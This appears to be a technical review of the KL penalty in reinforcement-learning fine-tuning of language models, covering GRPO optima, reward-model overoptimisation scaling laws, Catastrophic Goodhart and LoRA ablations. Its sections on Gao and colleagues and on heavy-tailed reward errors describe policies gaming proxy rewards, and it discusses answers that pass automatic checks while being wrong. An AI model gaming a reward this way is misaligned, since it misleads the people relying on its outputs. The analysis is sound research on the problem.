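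| Base rate | Optimum at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% | above 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | above 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 96% | above 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | above 99.99% |

At β = 1, the penalty strongly limits how much the behaviour can change. At β = 0.04, the value used in DeepSeekMath, the factor e^(1/β) is about 72 billion, so the optimal policy almost always produces the rewarded behaviour, even if the reference model shows it only once in a million responses.

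The difference comes from how much KL divergence is needed to make a behaviour certain. Setting q = 1 in kl(q, p) gives ln(1/p), which is 2.3 nats for a base rate of 10%, 4.6 nats for 1% and 13.8 nats for one in a million. The divergence therefore grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer. At β = 0.04, the penalty for making a 1% behaviour certain is 0.04 × 4.6 = 0.18, and the gain in reward is 0.99. Removing every response without the behaviour from the reference model's distribution makes the behaviour certain with the least KL divergence. *ThinkSafe* (2026) identifies this filtered distribution, with a safety classifier as the filter, as the best target in KL terms for safety training.

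Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, draw a more worrying conclusion from the same logarithm. They show that, for problems a model solves once in N attempts, the divergence needed to reach a target success rate grows in proportion to ln N, and they argue that this shift makes training on rare successes unstable. The bound is sound, but making success ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats, which adds little to the penalty when β is small. They also measured wrong answers that pass an automatic check, and these seem to me a more serious problem for rare successes.

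Human evaluators rechecked passing answers and found that 28% were wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to produce both a pass and a fail. On problems that took five to eight attempts, 49% were wrong. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the proportion of wrong answers among them stays the same. If 49% of the passing answers are wrong at the start, a pass rate of 100% would mean an accuracy of only 51%.

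The penalty also matters more when the incentive is weak. If a behaviour adds only 0.02 to the reward, then at β = 0.04 its odds grow by a factor of e^(0.02/0.04) = 1.65, which raises its rate from 10% to about 15%. A coefficient that barely limits the increase in correct answers can therefore hold back a stylistic habit that slightly improves the score.

### Responses with zero probability

The tilted policy multiplies each response's original probability by a positive factor, so a response with probability zero stays at zero for any reward and any positive β. Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO reweights what the base model can already do and cannot produce entirely new solutions.

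The argument is valid, but its premise rarely holds exactly. A language model gives every token, and therefore every response, a positive probability unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. Ni and colleagues therefore add a bound for small base rates. If the base rate is p, the gain is at most (e^(1/β) − 1) · p. At β = 0.04, this bound restricts the optimum only when p is below roughly one in 72 billion.

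Long responses can have very low probabilities. If success required 100 particular tokens, each with a probability of one half, the base rate would be about 10⁻³⁰, and the success rate at the optimum for β = 0.04 would still be negligible. Most tasks have a higher base rate, because many different texts count as correct and their probabilities add up. Where the base rate is that low, a run would almost never sample a success, whatever the KL penalty.

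Ni and colleagues tested how the effect of RL depends on the base model by training four-layer transformers from scratch to manipulate short strings. They trained each model on 67 million pretraining samples, then on 2,000 examples in SFT and 1,000 in GRPO. GRPO improved performance on an unfamiliar type of problem only when that type overlapped enough with what the model had learned earlier. This result fits the reweighting argument, but a sampling limit would explain it equally well, because a run on 1,000 samples has little chance of finding and reinforcing rare successes.

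Reweighting by reward also differs from making a model's most likely answers more likely. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them lowers the right answer to 31%, whereas the tilted policy raises it. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two kinds of training on the same models. After 500 steps on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.9% on MATH500 with a task reward and no KL penalty. Training it to make its most likely responses more likely gave 63.5% at the best checkpoint and 19.6% at the last, partly because those responses tend to be short. The reward evidently adds information that the base model's probabilities don't contain, even if training only redistributes them.

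### Mroueh's recursion for GRPO

GRPO's standardised advantages change the optimum, because the gap between the advantages of a right and a wrong answer is 1/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the reward. The gap changes as the success rate changes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows this through successive rounds of training. In each round, the old policy's success rate fixes the advantages, and the new policy maximises the resulting objective exactly. Its success rate is then

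pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−1/(β √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

where p_ref is the base rate and ε is here a small constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to the clipping range. In log-odds, each round starts again from the reference model and adds 1/(βσ), with σ from the previous round.

With a base success rate of 10% and β = 1, the reward's standard deviation σ starts at 0.3, so the first round adds 3.33 to the log-odds and raises the success rate to 76%. At that rate σ is 0.43, so the second round adds only 2.33 to the original log-odds, which gives 53%. The third round gives 45.2% and the fourth 45.3%, and the rate stays there. With β = 0.04, the first round adds 83 to the log-odds, which makes the success rate indistinguishable from 100%, and later rounds don't change it.

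Mroueh proves that every such resting point, or fixed point, lies above the base rate. There may be several, and one is almost always very close to 100%. For a base rate of 10%, this high fixed point is the only one when β is below about 0.70. For a base rate of one in a million, the threshold is about 0.14. DeepSeekMath uses a coefficient of 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 uses 0.001, both well below these thresholds.

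A typical KL coefficient therefore hardly limits the optimum for a behaviour that the reward directly favours. If a small run at β = 0.04 moves such a behaviour only from 10% to 15%, something other than the coefficient must explain the small change, most likely the budget or what the policy sampled.

### How far the assumptions matter

Mroueh's recursion makes three assumptions that do not hold in real training: the policy can be any probability distribution, each round finds the exact maximum, and there is no clipping.

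Whether each round maximises the objective exactly matters most when β is large. With β = 1, the recursion jumps from a base rate of 1% to 99.6% in the first round and then goes to 100%, but from a base rate of 10% it settles at 45%. The lower base rate ends higher because a rare success has such a large advantage. If the policy starting at 1% moved only a small part of the way in each round, it would stop near 15%, the first fixed point above its starting rate. At β = 0.04, neither base rate has an intermediate fixed point, so small and large moves lead to the same final rate.

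The main effect of clipping is that it can slow the policy's approach to a fixed point. It does not move the fixed points, because at a fixed point the new policy equals the old one, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. At β = 1, clipping could also change which fixed point the policy reaches.

The form of the penalty also makes some difference. Mroueh's analysis uses the exact reverse divergence, while the k3 term in GRPO has, on average, the gradient of the forward divergence. If we treat a whole response as a single token, training with that gradient settles at a rate q that satisfies √(q(1 − q)) = β(q − p), where p is the base rate. From a base rate of 10%, this gives 59% at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.04. Switching from the reverse divergence to this gradient therefore changes the result noticeably for the strong penalty (β = 1) but not for the usual one (β = 0.04).

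The assumption of unrestricted policies is harder to assess. One set of weights serves all prompts, so an update that helps on one may hurt on another, and a small adapter may be unable to represent the optimum. Mroueh shows that if the accumulated gap between the real and ideal policies, measured as total variation distance, approaches δ, the final success rate is within 2δ of the ideal one. This bound is too loose to be useful for a short run. At β = 0.04, the ideal policy's success rate rises from 10% to nearly 100% in the first round, so a real policy still near 10% is at a distance of about 0.9, and the bound allows any success rate.

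How quickly a real policy covers that distance depends on the learning rate. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that for small steps of ordinary gradient ascent, the change in log-probabilities per step is proportional to the learning rate. If each step adds 0.01 to the log-odds of success, a base success rate of 10% rises to 23% after 100 steps, with a divergence of at least 0.07 nats. A fully converged run of the plain objective at β = 1 ends at the same rate and can have the same divergence, so the final success rate and divergence are not enough to tell a short run from one with a strong penalty.

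Together with β, the reward gain and the divergences can show whether a run reached its optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, at the optimum of the plain objective, the reward gain equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward divergences. In the example, the gain is 0.13 and the two divergences also add up to 0.13, a ratio of 1. If the run used β = 0.04, the ratio at the optimum would be 0.04, so the run stopped far short of it. For GRPO, the ratio must be compared with β multiplied by σ. Both comparisons require the divergence in both directions, which few training logs contain.

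In Mroueh's own experiment, the success rate also rose less than the recursion predicts. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for one pass over the GSM8K training questions with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.000005, 16 responses per prompt and ten updates per batch. The average success rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. With this β, the recursion predicts nearly 100% for every prompt with a base rate above one in 100 million. By the data-processing inequality, the measured rise requires an average divergence of at least 0.07 nats on the test questions.

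Mroueh found that success rates moved closer to the predicted fixed points during training and then stopped improving, which he attributes to computational and statistical errors. The test questions were also new to the model, whereas the recursion describes the prompts it trains on. Questions the model never solved before training hardly improved, as the theory predicts for a base rate of zero. But Mroueh estimated each rate from only 50 samples, so some of these questions, like the unsolved Big-Math prompts, may have had a low but positive base rate. Their optimum would still have been close to 100%, but the run would have had too few successes to learn from.

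## Gao and colleagues: KL divergence as training proceeds

A run with a strong KL penalty and a run stopped early can finish with the same success rate and KL divergence, so it helps to look at how the divergence grows during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked it in PPO runs at OpenAI, most of them without a penalty. Their policies were GPT-3 models, now several generations old, but researchers still use and test the paper's scaling laws.

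Gao and colleagues mainly studied over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score under a learned reward model, a proxy for human judgement, but gets worse by human standards. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A reward model in the place of human judges

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many runs, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. For each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained the policy against a proxy and scored the result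 with the gold model. They shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a variance of 1.

Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. Both had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. The KL penalty coefficient was zero except in one set of experiments that varied it. The gold model and the proxies are the same kind of network, so they may share errors that a human would notice, and over-optimisation could look different if real people replaced the gold model.

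### Gold reward against the square root of the divergence

Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward in reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. (They call them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) The reward rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. It is back at zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which means about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With larger proxies, a stayed nearly constant and b shrank, so the peak came later. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

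The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters directly on preference pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods. The same formula fitted the models' win rates on a summarisation task, as judged by GPT-4. When the KL constraint was weak, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data.

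The formula is least reliable near d = 0, the range that matters most for small runs. Its slope, a − b − b ln d, becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails there. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but this version extrapolated much worse to large divergences. They chose the formula for its fit to long runs. Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, whose slope at zero is finite, fitted their data about as well, so there is little evidence for the infinite slope.

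Near the start of training, a straight line is a better guide to how reward changes with √KL. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers reported that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL. They explained that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, because the initial model has not yet been optimised for that reward, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. They took the straight line as a sign that the policy changed only slightly during most of their training.

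That last inference is doubtful. Suppose the reward has a normal distribution over the reference model's responses, with standard deviation σ. The exponentially tilted policy, which earns the most reward possible at a given divergence, gains exactly σ√(2 · KL), however large the divergence is. A policy that has moved a long way can therefore produce the same straight line. The same formula limits what small runs can gain. At 0.01 nats, the gain is at most 0.14 standard deviations, and at 0.1 nats it is at most 0.45. Near zero, the fitted law exceeds this limit.

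### Why the divergence grows with the square of the steps

In the runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. This follows from the quadratic growth of the divergence close to the reference model, which in terms of the weights is

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the total change in the weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly small changes in the weights alter the policy's probabilities. If every step moves the weights by the same amount v, then Δθ = kv after k steps, and

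KL ≈ ½ k² vᵀ F v

A run that would reach 8 nats after 1,000 steps would therefore be at about 2 nats after 500 and 0.08 nats after 100. The rate of a behaviour, by contrast, at first changes in proportion to the number of steps, so after 100 steps it might have made a tenth of its eventual change while the divergence was at 1% of its final value. A very low KL divergence in a short run is partly a result of this quadratic growth, and would appear even without a KL penalty.

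Steady movement is an idealisation. Each batch contains a limited sample of prompts and responses, so each update has a random part as well as a consistent one. The random parts partly cancel, so the divergence they cause grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. If the two parts contribute equally at step 100, the random part contributes ten times as much as the consistent part at step 10, and the total is 5.5% of its value at step 100 instead of the 1% that steady movement would give. In a very small run, much of the measured divergence may therefore be noise that does not increase the reward. The learning rate also matters. If it rises linearly from zero, as in a warm-up phase, the distance moved grows with the square of the number of steps and the divergence with the fourth power, so half the steps produce a sixteenth of the divergence.

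Gao and colleagues point out that PPO restrains movement away from the old policy, which also slows divergence from the initial policy even when β is zero. Their unpenalised runs therefore don't show how fast a policy would move without any restraint.

### The penalty as early stopping

In the experiments that varied the penalty, both the policy and the proxy had 1.2 billion parameters. With a stronger penalty, the divergence levelled off, and the gold reward levelled off earlier. But when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence, the curves for different coefficients overlapped. The penalty determined how far along the curve a run went, and an unpenalised run would have reached the same point if it had ended sooner. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, which means ending training before performance on an independent measure declines.

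A simplified calculation shows when the two should agree. Suppose the weights move along a single direction under plain gradient ascent, with a constant push from the reward and a pull from the penalty that grows with distance from the start. After k steps, the distance moved is proportional to k without the penalty and to (1 − e^(−ck))/c with it, where c is the learning rate times β times the curvature of the divergence in that direction. The unpenalised run therefore passes through every point that the penalised run reaches, but does so earlier.

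| Length of run, in units of 1/c steps | Distance lost to the penalty | KL divergence lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 90% |

A run much shorter than 1/c steps therefore produces almost the same result with or without the penalty. Lowering the learning rate or β increases 1/c, so the penalty takes longer to have an effect.

Training changes a real model in many directions at once, and the penalty most strongly limits the changes that alter the probabilities most. Penalised and unpenalised runs can therefore reach the same divergence with different policies. Gao and colleagues found that penalised runs scored higher on the proxy at a given KL divergence, as expected from an objective that favours a high proxy score at a low divergence. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

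The evidence comes from overlapping curves for one combination of policy and reward model, and Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's implicit restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. I would take the result as showing that a penalty and a shorter run can be interchangeable, but not as a rule for GRPO, where direct comparisons with and without the penalty are now available.

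Some KL penalties are too weak to act even as early stopping. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs with a coefficient of 0.001 and divergences that typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically below 0.1 units of reward. For that reward model, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The researchers thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

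### Best-of-n sampling and well-aimed changes

Gao and colleagues ran the same tests with best-of-n sampling, using the proxy to choose the response. They used the standard formula for its divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above can be derived from u, the fraction of the reference model's responses that have a lower reward than a given response. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n·u^(n−1), and the average of the logarithm of that density is the formula. It gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

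Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which many papers had claimed was exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the n samples almost never contain duplicates. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Ties in a verifiable reward also make the formula overestimate the divergence. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, picking a correct answer from eight samples whenever there is one gives a divergence of 0.95 nats, while the formula gives 1.20.

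For best-of-n, the gold reward followed d(a − bd), which peaks and then returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. Results for individual questions were much less regular. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer the proxy scored highest out of ten was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of a hundred described a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy, which had only 12 million parameters, scored this answer 0.90, while the gold model scored it −0.34.

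Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and it began to over-optimise at a higher KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

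Under the quadratic approximation, the rate of a behaviour with base rate p can change by at most about √(2 · KL · p(1 − p)), and only if the weights move in the best direction. If they move in a direction that is a tenth as effective at the same divergence, the same change in behaviour needs a hundred times the divergence. Raising a rate from 10% to 14% takes at least 0.008 nats, but would take about 0.8 in the less effective direction. A run with a smaller divergence than another may therefore have changed a particular behaviour more.

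### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

In theory, a small KL divergence can also allow a very large gain in proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true utility of a response and an error. They studied the case where the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

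Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³. Responses that score above 1,000 then have a total probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds 0.013 nats of KL divergence and increases the average reward by about 1.5. More extreme responses give a larger gain for less divergence: raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to one in ten thousand adds only 0.003 nats and increases the average reward by about 150. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t), raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to one in a thousand adds about 1 nat and increases the average reward by about 1. Targeting higher scores doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

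Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy can have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy's utility can be no higher than the reference model's in the limit. The result extends to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof does not assume that error and utility are independent.

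The reassuring result does require error and utility to be independent. If they are, and if both are light-tailed, utility has no upper limit and the reward is continuous, then the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. This appears to contradict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility were dependent, because responses that exploit the proxy's errors may also be worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

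The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist near the reference model, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so they can't rule out worse cases.

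Small on-policy runs have further protection. A response with a probability of one in a billion would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing among the 9.2 million samples in one pass of the DeepSeekMath run. If it did appear, GRPO's standardisation would limit its advantage to 7.94 in a group of 64, however extreme its score. The theorem also doesn't apply to a reward that can only be 0 or 1, because such a reward has no tail.

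### The 2026 re-examination

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, asked how the amount of preference data changes these laws. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons improved the gold reward, and that fewer than about 2,000 left a proxy little better than chance, but they found no clean law. Aouad and colleagues model the choice of a response as a selection among independent, normally distributed rewards. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the gain is at most

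σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term is the same σ√(2K) that the tilted policy attains, which confirms the square-root rise. The second is new. It means that more divergence stops helping once K passes roughly ln(pM), and that this limit rises very slowly. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons justifies only about 6 more nats.

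The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward with each dataset grew in line with √(ln M), with R² values from 0.95 to 0.99 across ten settings. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), so the data support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

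The theory explains the rise and the plateau but not the later fall. Its matching lower bound assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average. The fall must therefore come from systematic errors in real reward models. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model instead of training policies, so the evidence for the quadratic growth with steps and for the comparison of the penalty with early stopping still comes from the 2022 runs.

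The data term rarely sets the limit for a small run. Even if pM were only 1, ln(1 + 2pM) would be 1.1 nats, well above the 0.1 nats or less at which such a run may end. The bound on the run's gain therefore depends only on K. A proxy trained on too little data can still waste that small KL divergence by favouring the wrong responses from the first step.

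## Skywork-OR1 and low-rank adapters: runs with and without the penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with PPO and a learned reward model. Researchers have since made similar comparisons with GRPO and verifiable rewards, and the results look inconsistent. In most cases, setting the penalty coefficient β to zero changed average accuracy by less than two points. But in one long run, a β of only 0.001 pulled the policy back towards the reference model and stopped it improving. In one short run, the reward fell to zero without the penalty. Much of the difference probably comes from how far each policy had already moved and how long its responses were.

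### A bound that depends on the adapter's rank

Small runs often use LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a frozen d × k weight matrix W₀. B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The low rank limits the kinds of change training can make. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) asked whether this limit keeps the policy close enough to the reference model to make a KL penalty unnecessary.

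Their theory covers a single layer with sigmoid outputs, trained as a classifier by plain gradient descent. It assumes that the entries of A and B start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, that the inputs are random in the same way, and that the gradient never exceeds a limit G. For small changes, they derive

KL ≤ μ · e^μ, where μ = √(rk) · (‖B₀‖ · ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ · ‖ΔB‖)

Here A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices, ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix M can stretch a vector. Rottman and colleagues attribute the restraining effect of a low rank on the policy to the factor √r.

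However, the factor √r is unnecessary. By definition, M stretches a vector by at most ‖M‖, whatever the rank of M. The proof introduces √r by using a different measure of matrix size, the Frobenius norm, and then converting back to ‖M‖. Using ‖M‖ throughout removes the factor and gives a tighter bound.

The rank could still matter through the sizes of the matrices. Rottman and colleagues estimate these sizes and arrive at

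μ ≈ C · (2√r + √d + √k)², where C = η√k · G · t · (1 + η√k · G)^t

with learning rate η and t steps. (The last line of their derivation drops the factor √(rk).) For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, going from rank 4 to rank 128 raises this value by only 43%. With the learning rate and number of steps in their experiments and G = 1, μ is already about 650 at rank 4, so the bound permits more than e^650 nats.

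Rottman and colleagues offer the theorem as qualitative intuition and acknowledge that real models have many layers, softmax outputs and a different optimiser. The assumption about B also contradicts normal LoRA practice, which starts B at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first. The case for LoRA as a restraint therefore depends on the experiments.

### Three hundred steps on GSM8K

Rottman and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma-3-1B-it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, with an adapter on every linear layer. Each run lasted 300 steps with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.000005. They tried six adapter ranks from 4 to 128, each with β = 0.05 and with β = 0, for 36 runs in total with one random seed. They tested the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

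These are the average accuracies across the six ranks:

| Model | Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | β = 0.05 | 76.9% | 65.8% | 30.4% |
| | none | 76.9% | 65.7% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | β = 0.05 | 68.4% | 43.2% | 28.2% |
| | none | 68.6% | 43.1% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | β = 0.05 | 48.4% | 32.2% | 27.4% |
| | none | 49.9% | 32.1% | 26.7% |

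The penalty made almost no difference on the two mathematics tests, apart from a 1.5-point difference for Gemma on GSM8K. The GPQA scores are too noisy to show much. They move in steps of half a point, which implies a test of 198 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points.

Gemma's GSM8K results contain a pattern that does not show up in the averages. Without the penalty, accuracy rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, but with the penalty it showed no such rise and was only 46.4% at rank 128. That gap of 5.9 points is about three standard errors for a test of 1,319 questions, but it is the largest of 18 such gaps, and the other two models show nothing similar. The penalty may start to limit learning once an adapter is large enough to change the policy a lot.

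The study gives no scores for the models before training, so the matching accuracies could mean that the penalty did not hinder learning, or that the models learned little in 300 steps with or without it.

### Rank, learning rate and a collapse

In all three model families, the KL divergence grew with rank. Ranks of 64 and above produced roughly ten times as much as ranks of 16 and below. Rottman and colleagues conclude that a low rank acts as an implicit regulariser.

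Another explanation is that a higher rank acts like a higher learning rate. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, moves each parameter at a speed set mainly by the learning rate. A rank-128 adapter has 32 times as many parameters as a rank-4 adapter, and if their changes push the layer's output the same way, the output can change up to 32 times as fast. Many implementations multiply BA by a factor that shrinks as the rank grows, which could cancel this effect, but the paper doesn't report the factor. Training at rank 4 with a higher learning rate would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the policy then moved as far as it did at rank 128, the low rank itself would not have been the limit.

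Rottman and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. If this result holds, a low rank does not necessarily prevent the changes that increase the reward.

A further test on Gemma compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning, each with and without the penalty. KL divergence stayed about ten times lower in both adapter runs than in full fine-tuning, while the penalty reduced it only modestly. The final reward, which combined correctness with format, was just under 4.0 for the adapter with or without the penalty. Full fine-tuning ended at 3.0 with the penalty and at zero without it.

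In this case the penalty clearly made a difference. But the learning rate, apparently the same in all four runs, was five times that of the DeepSeekMath run, and full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA even with the penalty. The rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning. A lower rate might have prevented the collapse as well as the penalty did, but the study did not test one, and it used only one seed.

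### The second stage of Skywork-OR1

Skywork-OR1 is a family of open reasoning models from Skywork AI. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes their training, which used a modified GRPO and started from models that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training ran in stages, each with a higher limit on response length than the last. The rewards were 0 or 1.

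Skywork-OR1 tested the penalty by first training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with β = 0.001 and a limit of 8,000 tokens. Two second-stage runs then started from the resulting checkpoint with a limit of 16,000 tokens, one with β = 0.001 and the other with β = 0. Both used batches of 256 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and two updates per batch. The reference model was still the original distilled model, so the policy began the second stage some distance from it.

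With the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and accuracy on AIME24, the 2024 problems of the AIME competition, then improved little. He and colleagues concluded that the penalty was pulling the policy back to the reference model, and they set β to 0 in every stage for the models they released. They show the results only as curves, apparently from one run per setting. Still, the two runs shared a checkpoint and differed only in β, so this is fairly direct evidence that the penalty was responsible.

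This seems to contradict the calculations for a yes-or-no reward. According to Mroueh's recursion, a coefficient of 0.001 allows a success rate close to 100% for almost any realistic base rate. Raising the success rate from 50% to 100% requires a KL divergence of only ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty for that is 0.0007 standard deviations of the reward.

### The cost of drift in long responses

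The figure of 0.69 nats excludes changes in wording, length and style, which also add to the penalty. The reward and KL terms are averaged over the same tokens, so β is effectively the reward subtracted for each nat of sequence-level divergence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy has drifted from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token and writes 8,000-token responses. The sequence-level divergence is then 160 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.16 standard deviations of the reward. If the policy solves half the problems, the standard deviation is 0.5, so returning to the reference model would raise the objective as much as an accuracy gain of eight percentage points.

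Undoing the useless drift may damage what the policy had learned, because the same weights produce both. In theory, the policy could undo only the drift, and the optimum would still have a success rate near 100%, but training might not find a way there that avoids the damage. This is an inference, since He and colleagues did not separate useful from useless changes, but it fits both the theory and the stalled run.

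The reward gradient is also noisier than the KL gradient. GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, but most tokens have little effect on whether the answer is correct. The standardised outcome has a variance of 1, which is the sum of the contributions of all the tokens, so a typical token in an 8,000-token response changes the expected outcome by about 1/√8,000 = 0.011 standard deviations. The rest of its advantage is noise that averages out over many samples. The KL weight on a token that has become more probable can approach 0.001, so the reward's useful push may be only about ten times as strong, rather than the thousand times suggested by comparing β with a typical advantage of 1.

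The change in the length limit may explain why the policy moved away from the reference model in the first stage and back in the second. When the first stage of a related 7-billion-parameter run began, the 8,000-token limit cut off about 40% of responses, which scored zero. Most of the early gain in training accuracy came from fewer responses being cut off. By the end of that stage, the average response on AIME24 had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400.

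The second stage largely removed the reward for short responses. In another experiment by He and colleagues, response length began to rise as soon as the limit went up. The original model wrote long responses, so the penalty may have been pushing the model towards longer responses, which the reward no longer discouraged. But the run without the penalty had the same higher limit, so the limit alone can't explain why only the penalised run stalled.

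### Tied groups and very rare tokens

When all the responses to a prompt score the same, their advantages are zero and only the KL term acts. He and colleagues recognised that this gives the KL term more relative weight, and their training recipe drops such groups from the batch. But their published formula for this ablation applies the KL term to every prompt in the batch, including those with tied groups. If the code did the same and half the groups were tied, the KL term would act on twice as many responses as the reward, roughly doubling the effective β to 0.002. Even this stronger pull would not explain the stall unless the penalty from drift were also large.

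Tokens that the policy has nearly stopped using can also produce large KL gradients. At β = 0.001, the KL weight on a sampled token reaches 1, the size of a typical advantage, when the policy's probability for that token is about a thousandth of the reference model's.

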